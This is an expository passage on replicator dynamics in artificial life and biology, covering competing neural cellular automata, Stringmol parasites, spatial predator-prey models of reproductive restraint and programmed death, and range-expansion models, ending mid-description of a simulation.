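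A cell's state is a list of numbers, some of which are attack values and some defence values. When several networks propose changes to the same cell, each network's strength depends on how well its attack values match its rivals' defence values. The simulation converts these strengths into shares of the cell. A network whose share falls below a threshold loses the cell, and the others divide its share.

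Training then adjusts each network to minimise

loss = −log(total of its shares across the grid).

The loss falls as a network's territory grows, so these networks expand because their designers trained them to. They are also not digital replicators in the full sense, because a network spreads to new cells but leaves no offspring with altered weights, and it improves through training instead of selection among variants. Zhang and colleagues plan to add evolution, for example by letting the separated parts of a divided territory become independent lineages.

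The system can show whether competitors that all pursue territory end up with a single winner. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues present, they often did not. Three networks produced spiral waves, in which territory kept passing from one network to another. Several networks competed stably in another run, and in others pairs of networks formed regular structures together or gained and lost territory at the same time. The researchers call this cooperation, though two networks could also gain and lose territory together because they share a rival.

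This evidence is very preliminary because it comes from a short conference abstract that shows selected frames and does not report how often each outcome occurred. Sakana AI's *Petri Dish NCA* web page mentions early extinctions as a problem in long runs and suggests pretraining the networks to prevent them.

Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) also found takeovers. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, they report that without careful tuning the system often freezes, dissolves into noise or ends with one network holding every cell. They explain that once a pattern of interaction becomes dominant, training tends to reinforce it.

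To keep worlds varied, the researchers ran 30 at a time and scored each by how much its behaviour differed from that of past worlds and how much its appearance differed from that of current ones. Every five rounds, altered copies of high-scoring worlds replaced the lowest-scoring quarter. With seven networks per world, several persisted in every frame, and the mix was about 82% as even as possible. The worlds themselves are replicators here, and the researchers' scoring determines their fitness. A world that one network has taken over soon stops being novel, so the scoring tends to eliminate it. The networks inside still learned to expand, and in one world a network sent small clusters of cells across the grid to found distant colonies.

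Darlow's *Digital Ecosystems* (2026) went further by changing the loss used to train the networks. The new loss gives most weight to the worst-performing network and rewards equal populations, and the simulation reseeds any network that has almost died out. In its announcement of the work, Sakana AI describes learning itself as a stabilising force, because the loss pushes back networks that overextend. That stability comes at least partly from the new loss, since Berdica and colleagues found that training for territory alone can lead to a takeover.

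Even with these safeguards, the outcome depended on the training algorithm. Darlow started six runs from the same saved state, each with five networks. Under the simplest algorithm, all five settled into stable territories. Adding momentum, which keeps pushing a network in the direction of its recent changes, made dominance rotate among the networks, and at a high learning rate it shut one out permanently. With Adam, an algorithm that adapts the size of each change, one network briefly captured about 75% of the grid before collapsing.

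These are single runs, and Darlow presents them as exploratory. After only 94 steps, two reruns from the same saved state had different owners for 26% of the cells, mostly along contested borders. Darlow also attributes the coexistence partly to reseeding, and notes that turning reseeding off would show whether any of these communities can sustain themselves.

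## Stringmol: copying slowly to survive parasites

Darlow's simulation reseeds networks that have almost died out. Stringmol, an artificial chemistry developed at the University of York, has no such safeguard, and whole populations often go extinct. Its replicators are strings of symbols that copy one another rather than themselves. A parasite, which is a string that others copy but that copies nothing in return, can multiply until too few copiers are left. In the populations that survived parasites, replicators evolved to copy more slowly.

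### How one string copies another

*Diversity From a Monoculture* (Hickinbotham, Clark et al., 2010) describes strings built from 33 symbols. Seven symbols are instructions, and the rest mostly serve as binding sites and markers. Two strings can bind if a stretch of one complements a stretch of the other, and a closer match makes binding more likely. The position of the match determines which string starts running its program. The hand-written replicator used to start each simulation has a program that copies its partner symbol by symbol.

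The first replicator has 65 symbols, and copying it takes 240 time steps. Each symbol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being copied wrongly, so about one copy in 1,500 contains such an error. Strings also decay at random, so a type persists only while other strings keep copying it.

In *What is a Parasite?*, Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021) call a string P parasitic on a string R if R increases the number of copies of P but P does not increase the number of copies of R. In the simplest case, P cannot start a reaction with R. In a stranger case, P copies R but destroys the original, so the number of copies of R stays the same. A string that is parasitic on one partner may copy another, so parasitism is a relation between two strings, not a fixed trait of either.

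### Why well-mixed populations die out

Hickinbotham's group ran 1,000 trials in a well-mixed container that held about 350 strings. Every population died out, most commonly after about 750,000 time steps. Usually, a mutant appeared that could not copy itself, but the existing replicators copied it faster than they copied one another. The mutant multiplied and the last replicators decayed, leaving no strings that could make copies.

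A simplified calculation shows why such a population does not recover. Let s be the number of replicators divided by the maximum number of strings the container can hold. Suppose that, when there is room for offspring, other strings copy each replicator 2s times during its lifetime and each parasite 2.4s times. Both numbers depend on s because both types need a replicator to copy them.

Replicators need one copy each to maintain their numbers, so they decline once s falls below 1/2. Parasites increase relative to replicators at every density and eventually push s below that level. The parasites keep increasing, if there is room, until s falls to 1/2.4 (about 0.42). Below that, both types decline, but the replicators decline faster.

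The shortage of copiers therefore never removes the parasite's advantage. Tierra's parasites also needed hosts, but a Tierra host copies itself and can recover when it is rare, whereas a rare Stringmol replicator has hardly any partners left to copy it.

Some populations lasted much longer than others. In 30 trials, types came to depend on one another in a hypercycle, in which each type helps another to multiply. In one of these trials, neither of the two partners could copy itself. One had lost a binding site, which made it shorter and quicker to copy. The pair dominated the population for about 3 million time steps before a parasite destroyed it.

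Parasites need not be deadly when they first appear. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, modelled parasites that switch between an unfolded shape, which replicators can copy, and a folded shape, which they cannot. A parasite that spends enough time folded can coexist with replicators even in a well-mixed population. But parasites that fold less, or bind to replicators more readily, displace milder ones, so parasites become more harmful until the replicators die out.

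Even without parasites, copying others puts a replicator at a disadvantage. In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (2016), Colizzi and Hogeweg let replicators evolve how readily they bind to a partner to copy it. Those that bound less readily spent more time available to be copied, so they left more offspring. On a grid, the binding rate fell to about the minimum that the population needed to survive. When the researchers mixed the population, the rate fell too low and the replicators died out.

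### Selection among waves

On a grid, parasites can wipe out the replicators around them without reaching those elsewhere. Boerlijst and Hogeweg studied a related effect in 1991, in a hypercycle whose members also multiply on their own. If types interact only with their neighbours, hypercycles of five or more types form rotating spiral waves. A parasite that depends on one type then has difficulty reaching areas where that type is abundant. In a version of the model on the website Complexity Explorables, parasites destroy a cycle of three types but on average cannot overrun cycles of six or nine.

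The spirals also compete with one another. According to lecture slides from Utrecht University, faster-rotating spirals take over the territory of slower ones, and all long-term descendants come from a spiral's core. Selection can then favour a higher decay rate, or earlier death, probably because types that die sooner make way sooner for the next type in the cycle, which speeds up the rotation. *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions* (Boerlijst and Hogeweg, 1995) describes this as a shift of selection to the level of spirals, which can favour traits that clearly harm the individual.

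Replicators and parasites tend to form travelling waves instead. Replicators spread into empty space at the front, and parasites multiply behind them until the local population collapses and leaves empty space again. Takeuchi and Hogeweg followed individual waves and found that the parasites in each wave became more harmful as the wave aged.

New waves usually began when a few replicators escaped from the parasites of an old one. Weak parasites made escape easier and made small new waves less likely to collapse. The parasites in a new wave descended from a small group in the old wave and inherited that group's weakness. Selection between waves therefore favoured milder parasites, while selection within waves favoured more harmful ones. Together, these pressures kept both replicators and parasites alive. Parasites did not keep getting weaker, because stronger ones could invade regions where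 the parasites were too weak.

Over a longer period, the parasites bound more readily to replicators but spent more time folded, when nothing could copy them. Folding had no other function in this version of the model, so it is a form of restraint. The waves became smaller and more numerous as this restraint evolved.

Strong parasites can also push replicators towards expansion. Colizzi and Hogeweg fixed how much more readily replicators bound to parasites than to one another, and let the replicators' overall binding rate evolve. When replicators bound to parasites 10% to 40% more readily, they formed small, chaotic waves, and the binding rate stayed fairly low. At 70% or more, few replicators escaped from the back of a wave, so large areas stayed empty. Replicators with higher binding rates invaded these areas faster, so selection pushed the rate to its maximum. At 50% to 60%, either result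 could occur, depending on the starting conditions.

This is expansion into empty space, and it was worthwhile because parasites had created that space. Waves alone therefore do not explain why replication would slow down. Colizzi and Hogeweg found that parasites evolved to be weaker when copying took longer, but the researchers set the copying time. In Stringmol, copying time can evolve because it depends on the strings' programs.

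### Defences that evolved on the grid

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg put Stringmol on a grid in a 2021 preprint, *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasites*. Strings react only with those in the eight surrounding cells, and the simulation discards offspring if there is no free cell nearby. Opposite edges of the grid join, so waves never meet a boundary.

About half of the runs ended in extinction. In the others, replicators and parasites formed travelling waves. Stepney and Hickinbotham report that in the runs that survived the early phase, replication slowed while populations grew.

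Part of the slowdown came from programs running instructions that had no effect. While a replicator and a parasite are bound together, no other replicator can copy the parasite. A long reaction that produces nothing can therefore keep the parasite from multiplying, although it also keeps the replicator occupied.

A delay can also reduce the advantage of being short. Suppose copying time is proportional to length, so a replicator of 65 symbols takes 240 steps to copy and a parasite half as long takes 120. Replicators then copy the parasite twice as fast as they copy one another. If their program adds 240 idle steps to every reaction, the times become 480 and 360 steps. Replicators now take twice as long to copy one another, but the parasite's speed advantage falls from 100% to 33%.

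The preprint also reports that replicators evolved higher mutation rates. The copy instruction has a fixed error rate, so the increase must have come from how the programs used it. Higher mutation rates may help replicators escape parasites. In two of the 1,000 well-mixed trials, a parasite had begun to overrun the population when a new replicator appeared that the parasite could not bind to. But copying errors also turn replicators into parasites, so a higher mutation rate adds to the danger.

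Another defence was a check that distinguished a replicator's own kind from other strings. In the original replicator, all the instructions that run during copying belong to one string. In evolved replicators, execution often flips back and forth between the two partners, which Stepney and Hickinbotham describe as a protection against parasites. Flipping could serve as a check because the reaction then depends on the partner having suitable instructions in the right places, which a close relative probably has but a shortened parasite may lack. Stringmol's replicators had to evolve this method themselves, whereas in the Avida experiments on suicide the simulation identified relatives for the organisms.

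These runs produced communities of long replicators and subdued parasites. Added length slows copying, because a partner has to copy every symbol, but it also leaves room for code that screens partners. Tierra's programs, by contrast, shrank when all of them received equal processor time. Stringmol's parasites persisted, and the replicators kept changing in response to them. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, summarise a later study of spatial Stringmol that found a range of new behaviours in this arms race.

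### Restraint or self-defence

Slower copying probably helps Stringmol's replicators because delays hurt parasites more. This makes it closer to self-defence than to restraint that spares a food supply. Surviving populations grew as copying slowed, and nothing indicates that slow copiers left space or energy unused for others.

Slow copying is an unusual kind of self-defence because a string's program mainly affects how fast it copies its partner. Much of the harm from a delay falls on the partner, but some falls on the slow copier, since no other string can copy it while it remains bound. By contrast, the reluctance to bind that evolved in Colizzi and Hogeweg's model without parasites left a replicator free for others to copy.

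On a grid, holding back a parasite mainly benefits neighbours, which are often relatives. *Simulating the origins of life* (2017) makes a similar argument about copying in general. It treats replicators as altruists because they copy others to their own disadvantage, and it attributes their survival to slow diffusion, which keeps relatives close together. Slower copying may therefore protect a lineage even when it does not help the slow copier itself.

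The evidence for slower copying comes only from populations that lasted long enough to evolve it. Counting the extinct runs, slower copying evolved in at most about half of the spatial experiments. According to Stepney and Hickinbotham, the usual view is that parasites in well-mixed systems instead drive replication to become ever more efficient, and extinction can follow.

Stepney and Hickinbotham credit the spatial patterns, not slow copying, with preventing extinction. The waves may have kept replicators alive long enough for slower copying and other defences to evolve. If so, whether a run got that far could depend on chance and grid size. Colizzi and Hogeweg found that the large waves produced by strong parasites were stable only if the grid was large enough to contain them. They showed these waves on a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells, compared with 512 by 512 for the smaller, chaotic ones.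 A population might therefore go extinct on a small grid when a larger one would have allowed slower copying to evolve.

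## Simulated predators and pathogens that limit their own reproduction

Slow copying helps Stringmol's replicators because it hurts parasites more. In grid simulations of predators and prey, slow reproduction evolves because it leaves food for a predator's descendants, so it is restraint in the ordinary sense. Because these models have very few rules, researchers have found what the restraint depends on, but they still disagree about how to explain it.

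### Empty cells, prey and predators

*Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution* (Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam, 2002) uses a square grid on which each cell is empty, holds prey or holds a predator. At each time step, prey spread into each neighbouring empty cell with probability g. Predators spread into each neighbouring prey cell with probability τ, replacing the prey, and die with probability v, leaving their cells empty. The same rules describe a disease if the prey are healthy hosts and the predators are infected ones, in which case τ measures how easily the disease spreads.

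Offspring inherit their parent's τ, sometimes with a small change up or down. No other trait evolves, and predators move only by reproducing. Predators are not scored by any formula, so a strain succeeds only by leaving descendants. A higher τ is expansionist in that predators copy themselves faster and, because every birth uses up a prey cell, take food before others can.

In a well-mixed population, τ should rise as far as the model allows. If prey occupy a fraction h of the cells, a predator with four neighbours produces about 4τh offspring per step, and the population holds steady when this equals the death rate, v. With v at 0.2 and τ at 0.33, prey occupy about 15% of cells. A mutant with a τ of 0.45 leaves about 1.36 times as many offspring as a resident (0.45/0.33), so it takes over. Prey then fall to about 11% of cells, but the shortage affects every strain equally, and a still faster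 mutant can invade. This tragedy of the commons ends when τ reaches 1 and prey occupy only 5% of cells.

Stacey, Gros and Bar-Yam (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics*, found that τ evolved to 1 when they mixed the population. On a grid, with v at 0.2 and g at 0.1, τ settled at about 0.33. Populations that started below that value evolved to reproduce faster, and those that started above it evolved to reproduce more slowly.

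The restraint was only partial, because even the slowest predators on the grid had a τ of about 0.2, four times the minimum a well-mixed population needs to survive. A population with that minimum rate dies out on a grid.

### How a fast strain rises and dies out

A mutant with a high τ does well at first because its offspring reach neighbouring prey before slower predators do. Soon most of the predators around it are its own descendants. They eat the prey faster than it grows back, and since prey spreads only from neighbouring cells, the patch empties. The predators cannot cross empty ground, so they die. Prey later returns from outside the patch, followed by slower predators.

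Selection against faster strains takes many generations to show. In one set of runs, Rauch and colleagues found that τ settled at about 0.3. Slower strains declined from the start. Faster strains at first grew much more quickly than the 0.3 type. They began to decline after about 30 generations on average, but had more living descendants than the 0.3 type until roughly generation 200. A run stopped after 50 generations would therefore appear to show that selection favours the fastest predators.

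New fast mutants also keep appearing and do well for a while, so any snapshot of the population includes some of them, but the average stays moderate because they later die out.

Stacey and colleagues followed single mutants with a τ of 0.45 in a population with a τ of 0.33. The mutant's lineage was more likely to survive than a resident's for about the first 74 generations, and less likely after that. None of 10,000 such mutants took over. The change in survival over time is better evidence that selection turned against the fast strain than the lack of takeovers is. In a population of N predators, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over in about one of every N trials. A grid of 250 by 250 cells can hold tens of thousands of predators, so 10,000 mutants of that kind could all fail by chance.

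The researchers then tested how much the outcome depends on descendants staying near their ancestors. They swapped pairs of isolated predators that had identical surroundings, such as a fast and a slow predator that each had three prey neighbours and one empty neighbour. A swap did not immediately change either predator's food supply, but it moved the fast one to a part of the grid that its relatives had not stripped of prey. With these swaps, fast mutants took over in 1,425 of 10,000 trials. The effect became detectable when the simulation made about a quarter of the possible swaps.

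When Stacey and colleagues gave each cell four fixed neighbours chosen at random from the whole population, the fast strain still took over in 2,233 of 10,000 trials. In such a network, a lineage can reach any other part of the population in a few generations. On a grid, it has to spread through the cells in between, and a fast strain uses up its food before it gets far. Restraint in these models therefore depends on distance as well as local contact, whereas energy theft in the Z80 soups stayed low even in well-mixed populations.

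Most of this work comes from one research group, at the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), but the central result does not depend on that group. Rauch and colleagues began by reproducing others' findings from similar models, and they credit earlier work with showing that τ settles at an intermediate value if the grid is large enough.

### A signal of crowding

The predators described so far reproduce at the same rate whether food is plentiful or scarce. *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication* (Werfel and Bar-Yam, 2004) simulates predators that can vary their rate. A predator surrounded by other predators sends a short-range signal, and its neighbours can change their reproduction rate while they receive it. The size and direction of the change are heritable, so evolution could have produced predators that respond to crowding by reproducing faster.

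Predators consistently evolved to reproduce less when they received the signal and more when they did not. A predator with a single fixed rate has to compromise between crowded and uncrowded places. With the signal, selection could favour rapid expansion in uncrowded places and restraint in crowded ones.

The predator that sends the signal gives up nothing, because it has no free neighbouring cell to reproduce into. The loss falls on neighbours that could still reproduce. In a simulation that NECSI describes, predators that used the signal eventually drove predators that did not extinct, even though those predators could also evolve a lower fixed reproduction rate. Werfel and Bar-Yam report the same result across a range of spatial models. They also found that selfish predators introduced into a restrained population always died out, because their equally selfish offspring clustered around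 them and exhausted the food.

The designers decided when a predator signals, and only the response evolved. The experiments therefore do not test whether restraint would survive if predators signalled falsely to make their neighbours hold back. Markers of altruism that were easy to produce failed in Avida, so how easily a signal can be faked may matter a good deal.

Werfel and Bar-Yam connect their result to the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued in 1962 that animals judge how crowded they are and limit their breeding to match. His argument relied on selection between groups, and many biologists rejected it because selection within groups, which favours selfish individuals, should act much faster.

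### Predators that evolve to die early

An individual that dies earlier than necessary loses its remaining chances to reproduce. In *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems*, Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015) asked whether such early death could evolve without any benefit to the individual. In their model, a predator exhausts the food in its cell with probability v per step, which kills it and leaves the cell empty. A predator can also die of internal causes with probability q per step, leaving living prey behind. Both q and the reproduction rate τ are heritable.

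In a well-mixed population, the strain with the lowest value of (v + q)/τ wins. Selection therefore pushes q down to 0 and τ up to 1, so predators live as long as their food lasts and reproduce as fast as they can.

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2017) report in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* that q, the predators' intrinsic mortality rate, rose well above zero on the grid at every setting of food growth (g) and consumption (v) they tested. With g and v both at 0.05, q settled at 0.185. A predator then lived about 4 steps on average instead of 20, and nearly four in five predators died with prey left in their cell.

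In that run, τ evolved to its maximum of 1, and the predators limited themselves through shorter lifespans rather than slower reproduction. Anyone who measured only their reproduction rate would have seen expansion up to the designers' limit. When the researchers held q at zero, predators evolved lower reproduction rates, as in the earlier models.

Werfel and colleagues also introduced single mutants into established populations. When residents could not die early, mutants whose descendants could evolve early death took over 44 to 1,300 times as often as mutants without this ability. In 4.5 million trials, mutants that never died early failed to take over any population whose residents did. Neutral mutants would have taken over at least 18 times in that many trials, even on a grid of 500 by 500 cells, so selection clearly worked against the longer-lived type. In a well-mixed population with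 the values above, the same mutant would leave 4.7 times as many offspring as a resident.

These trials answer a standard objection to programmed death. Thomas Kirkwood, a biologist of ageing whom Werfel and colleagues quote, argued that any such programme is vulnerable to cheating, because an individual whose programme had broken would live longer while benefiting from the early deaths of others, so its type should spread. In the simulations, longer-lived strains did spread at first, and could stay ahead for hundreds of generations before their descendants ran short of food. The invaders probably started with the residents' high reproduction rate, which would have made them use food more heavily than a long-lived strain that had evolved on its own. The trials are therefore weaker evidence about a cheater that lives longer but reproduces slowly.

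Kowald and Kirkwood made a broader criticism in 2015, which Werfel and colleagues cite, that programmed death evolves only under special conditions. Earlier models had needed assumptions such as frequent deadly epidemics among relatives, nearly isolated groups or fertility that already declined with age. Werfel and colleagues reply that theirs needs only limited dispersal and limited food, both of which are common in nature. They tested about a dozen changes to the rules, and some of the results, all with g and v at 0.05, show how far that reply holds:

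| Change to the model | Evolved chance of early death per step |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Offspring can replace neighbouring predators | 40% |
| Predators trade places locally | 5.3% |
| Prey reproduce at a third of the normal rate while predators feed on them | 1.0% |
| Prey reproduce at half the normal rate while predators feed on them | 0 |
| Prey offspring land up to five cells away | 0 |

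Programmed death disappeared under the last two changes, even though predators still placed their offspring next to themselves. In both cases, prey recovered so easily that a greedy strain no longer depleted its own surroundings. With prey landing up to five cells away, faster consumption (raising v from 0.05 to 0.2) brought the chance of early death back up to 40%. "Limited food" therefore means that predators can exhaust a patch faster than it recovers, not just that food is finite.

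When prey could reappear in empty cells without other prey nearby, the predators' evolution depended on how quickly the prey reappeared. If prey reappeared quickly, predators did not evolve to die early. At a slower rate of 0.005 per step, selection favored restraint over expansion, and predators evolved the highest death rate the model allowed, each living for a single step.

The same dispersal range could lead to collapse or restraint, depending on the size of the world. When predators could place offspring up to three cells away, populations on a grid of 250 by 250 cells evolved ever greater consumption until they ate all the prey and died out. On a 500 by 500 grid, three of ten populations survived, and on a 750 by 750 grid, all of them did.

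Restrained reproduction did not always save a population either. The researchers tried 25 combinations of food growth and consumption. In eight of them, all with slow food growth, predators that could not die early went extinct even on grids of 2,000 by 2,000 cells, although their reproduction rate could evolve. Populations that could evolve earlier death survived in all 25 combinations.

### Kin selection, group selection or neither

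Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"*, argue that the usual concepts of evolutionary biology cannot explain these results. An individual's fitness normally means its expected number of offspring, and the fast predators are fitter by that measure, yet they die out. Group selection requires distinct groups, but Rauch and colleagues point out that patches of predators on the grid continually merge and break up, without clear boundaries. Goodnight and colleagues argue that kin selection doesn't describe the mechanism either. They propose measuring success over many generations and treating the environment as something that offspring inherit along with their genes, so that a greedy predator passes on a depleted patch as well as a high τ.

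Other biologists think kin selection fully explains this restraint. Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, describe restraint as a form of altruism that can evolve when offspring stay close to their parents, because the benefits of restraint and the harm from greed then fall mainly on others with the same trait.

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) applies this reasoning to parasites that share a host. In a simple version, each parasite has a competitiveness z between 0 and 1. Its share of the host's resources is proportional to its own z, but the total yield of the host is 1 minus the group's average z. If r is the relatedness of the parasites in a host, selection settles at

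z = 1 − r.

Identical parasites (r = 1) do not compete and get the full yield. Competition destroys half the yield when relatedness is one half, and all of it when the parasites are unrelated. During a long infection, competition inside the host can also favour increasingly harmful parasites, but these spread less well to new hosts, so they contribute little to later generations. A patch of prey on the grid resembles a host in this respect.

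Two of the simulation results support the kin-selection account. In the swapping experiment, exchanged predators kept the same immediate surroundings but moved away from their relatives, and restraint was no longer protected. The other result comes from a version of the lifespan model in which offspring received the average of two parents' traits. Predators evolved both slower reproduction and early death when the second parent came from nearby, but neither when it came from anywhere in the population. Offspring in the latter case still landed in the patch that one parent had shaped, so inheriting an environment was not enough unless the predators that shared the patch also shared the trait.

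Still, kin selection alone does not predict how much restraint will evolve. A donation in Avida harms the donor and helps the recipient by fixed amounts, whereas the harms and benefits of restraint in the predator models build up over dozens of generations as prey disappear and return. Lively (2009) describes two relatedness models of parasites competing for a host. In one, more infections by unrelated parasites select for faster reproduction within the host, and in the other they select for slower reproduction.

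Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Stacey (2015), in *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, notes that biologists have described multilevel selection in several mathematical forms, not all of them equivalent. One form can be converted into inclusive fitness, the quantity used in kin selection theory, so supporters of multilevel selection and kin selection may be describing the same process. Later work supports Goodnight and colleagues on the narrower point that offspring counts can mislead. Doulcier and colleagues (2020) argue that fitness cannot serve as a general predictor of long-term success, because comparing the fitness of two types requires an environment that does not change irreversibly. Both the multilevel and kin selection accounts predict that restraint disappears when descendants mix freely with the rest of the population.

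### Tests with bacteria and viruses

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this prediction with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that infects it. They spread both across a large network of subpopulations and controlled migration between them. Both "rapacious" and "prudent" viruses evolved. The rapacious viruses displaced the prudent ones when the two competed for the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was spatially restricted, while rapacious ones evolved when it was not.

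This is close to what the grid models predict. The experimenters chose the migration pattern but not which viruses reproduced. The experiment is good evidence that limited movement can favour restraint in living organisms, but it provides little evidence about how often movement is this limited in natural virus populations.

Nahum and colleagues tested a different kind of feedback, using three strains of *E. coli* that compete like rock, paper and scissors. One strain makes a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The toxin-maker kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker because making the toxin slows growth even more.

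Faster growth can harm the resistant strain in this system. If it grows faster, it displaces more of the toxin-makers, leaving fewer to kill the sensitive strain, which then spreads and displaces the resistant one. Within any one patch, a faster resistant variant still beats a slower one, but its patch is more likely to disappear. As with the predators, restraint can win only if the harm from faster growth falls mostly on the faster variants themselves.

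The researchers grew the bacteria in 96-well plates, and every 12 hours they moved some cells between wells and diluted each well into fresh food. They ran three treatments with five replicates each. In the first, all three strains were present and cells migrated only between neighbouring wells. In the second, cells could migrate between any wells. In the third, migration was local but the resistant strain lived alone. At the end, the researchers took eight samples of the resistant strain from every replicate and tested them in competition with their common ancestor.

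The resistant strain was the weakest competitor when it had evolved alongside both other strains and migration was local. It was significantly stronger when either condition was missing, so local migration did not produce the same restraint without feedback from the other strains. The predator models contain a similar feedback, because a strain that eats too quickly runs out of prey.

Restraint in this experiment means growing less competitively than in the other treatments. The resistant strain had room to improve because it began with a mutation that impaired its growth, and subdividing the population could slow that improvement even if selection did not favour slow growth. Nahum and colleagues examined this possibility by simulating their plates. Faster growth evolved when they shuffled the wells that held only resistant cells and left the other strains' wells in place. This supports the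 view that it matters whether patches of slow growers stay together.

With unrestricted migration, the simulation tended to lose strains in the long run, whereas all three strains persisted in the laboratory until the experiment ended. The researchers suspect that some would have died out in a longer experiment. Coexistence may also depend on conditions that simple models omit. Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023) grew three such strains in small 3D-printed chambers in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*. The strains met the requirements for rock-paper-scissors competition but showed neither clear cycles nor long-term coexistence.

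Moderate pathogens outside the laboratory are weak evidence for this mechanism, because a pathogen that kills its host too soon may have less time to spread, which would favour moderation even in a well-mixed population. Stacey and colleagues note that such trade-offs are hard to demonstrate in living populations, and that low virulence does not show that one exists. *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* (2018) cites studies suggesting that the trade-off may itself arise from spatial structure, which would make the two explanations harder to separate.

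Models with one predator and one prey species produce large population swings as patches empty and refill, but ecologists do not widely observe such swings in nature. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) found that restraint evolves without them when a model contains many species. An aggressive predator that eats several kinds of prey can eliminate the more vulnerable ones while the others keep its numbers high. This permanently reduces its food supply, whereas the patches that predators empty in the simpler models later refill.

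## Simulated range expansion: selection where empty space remains

In the predator models, a greedy lineage dies out because it exhausts the food around it and cannot cross the empty ground beyond. At the edge of an expanding population, a lineage can move from depleted ground to unused resources. Most artificial worlds, including Tierra's soup, fill up too early to show what evolves at such an edge. Biologists interested in invasive species have built simulations in which a population keeps spreading for thousands of generations. These simulations are a better test of whether selection favours expansion into empty space.

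### The speed of a front

A standard model, which dates from 1937, describes a population that grows and spreads at random along a line. Uncrowded individuals multiply at a rate r, and growth slows to zero as the local population approaches its carrying capacity. The dispersal rate, D, measures how quickly random movement spreads individuals out. The front of the population settles into a steady advance at speed

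v = 2√(rD).

The carrying capacity does not appear in the formula, because the few individuals at the sparse leading edge set the pace.

Suppose the resident type has r = 1 and D = 1, so it advances at a speed of 2. A mutant grows more slowly, with r = 0.8, but disperses further, with D = 1.5. On its own it would advance at 2√1.2, or about 2.19. According to Déforet, Carmona-Fontaine and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution at the Edge of Expanding Populations*, a mutant can take over the edge if its own front speed, v₂, exceeds the resident's, v₁. While the mutant is rare, its share of the edge grows at a rate of

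(v₂² − v₁²) / 4D₂ = (4.8 − 4) / 6 ≈ 0.13 per unit of time.

The mutant therefore grows from 0.1% of the population at the edge to about 10% in roughly 35 units of time. In a well-mixed population with room to grow, its ratio to the resident would instead fall by about 18% per unit of time.

By the same rule, a mutant that disperses 50% faster can lose up to a third of its growth rate and still lead the front. Selection at the edge favours a high product of r and D, not necessarily the maximum of either. Déforet and colleagues simulated populations in which one trait could rise only as the other fell along a straight line, and the populations evolved to the point on the line with the highest front speed. If r and D had to add up to 2, for example, both would be 1 at that point.

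The researchers tested the rule on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that swarms across soft gel. In dozens of repeated experiments, swarming colonies had evolved "hyperswarmers", which have several flagella (the whip-like structures bacteria swim with). Hyperswarmers disperse about twice as fast as ordinary cells but grow about 10% more slowly, so by the formula their front should advance about a third faster. They lost to ordinary cells in well-mixed liquid, but on gel they took over the edge even when ordinary cells outnumbered them ten to one at the start. Ordinary cells placed in a hyperswarmer colony did not take over its edge, as the rule predicts.

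### When the fastest type does not win

The rule holds on average and given enough time. When Déforet and colleagues added random births and deaths to their model, slower types sometimes took over the edge and faster ones sometimes failed to. Chance can also let one type take over part of the front when no type has an advantage. *Competition at the front of expanding populations* (2026) describes experiments by Hallatschek and colleagues in which spreading microbes separated into single-type sectors, although the types grew equally fast. A type's control of part of the front is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it.

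A fast mutant also has to reach the edge, which keeps moving away from it. Déforet and colleagues placed hyperswarmers at different distances behind the edge of an ordinary colony and checked the edge six hours later. The starting distance mattered more than the number of hyperswarmers. They calculated that each additional 1.1 mm of distance required about 2.7 times as many hyperswarmers to make up the same share of the edge.

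Even when the faster-spreading type takes over the edge completely, the slower type remains in the area it has already filled. The faster type therefore takes over the edge and any territory colonised from it, but not the whole population. Déforet and colleagues add that a faster-growing type may catch up once the edge has passed and the ground is crowded.

The rule can fail more fundamentally if individuals multiply poorly when alone. Déforet and colleagues assume that growth is fastest at the edge, where resources are most plentiful. Korolev (2015), in *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations*, modelled populations that shrink wherever their density falls below a threshold, as can happen when animals struggle to find mates. Individuals that disperse quickly tend to land where there are too few others to multiply. Their arrival raises the density there, which helps later arrivals,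 including slow dispersers that took less risk.

In Korolev's model, selection favours faster dispersal if the threshold is below a quarter of the carrying capacity and slower dispersal if it is above. With a threshold of 20%, simulated populations evolved the highest dispersal rate the model allowed. With a threshold of 35%, dispersal fell to zero and the invasion stopped, although the population could spread at first and empty space remained ahead of it.

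This exception could matter for digital replicators that depend on one another, such as those in Stringmol. A string that moved far ahead of the others would have no partner to copy it, so it would leave no descendants.

### What evolves at a moving edge

In *Trade-offs and the evolution of life-histories during range expansion*, Burton, Phillips and Travis (2010) simulated reproduction, dispersal and competitive ability evolving together. Each individual divides a fixed amount of resources among these three traits. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, with occasional mutations.

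The world is a strip of patches 20 rows wide and 15,000 columns long. An individual's average number of offspring is its reproductive share of the budget multiplied by a maximum, R. Each offspring moves to a neighbouring patch with a probability equal to its dispersal share. The young in a patch then compete, and each survives with probability

K × its own competitive share / the sum of all competitive shares in the patch,

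or with certainty if this exceeds 1. K is the number of individuals that a patch can support.

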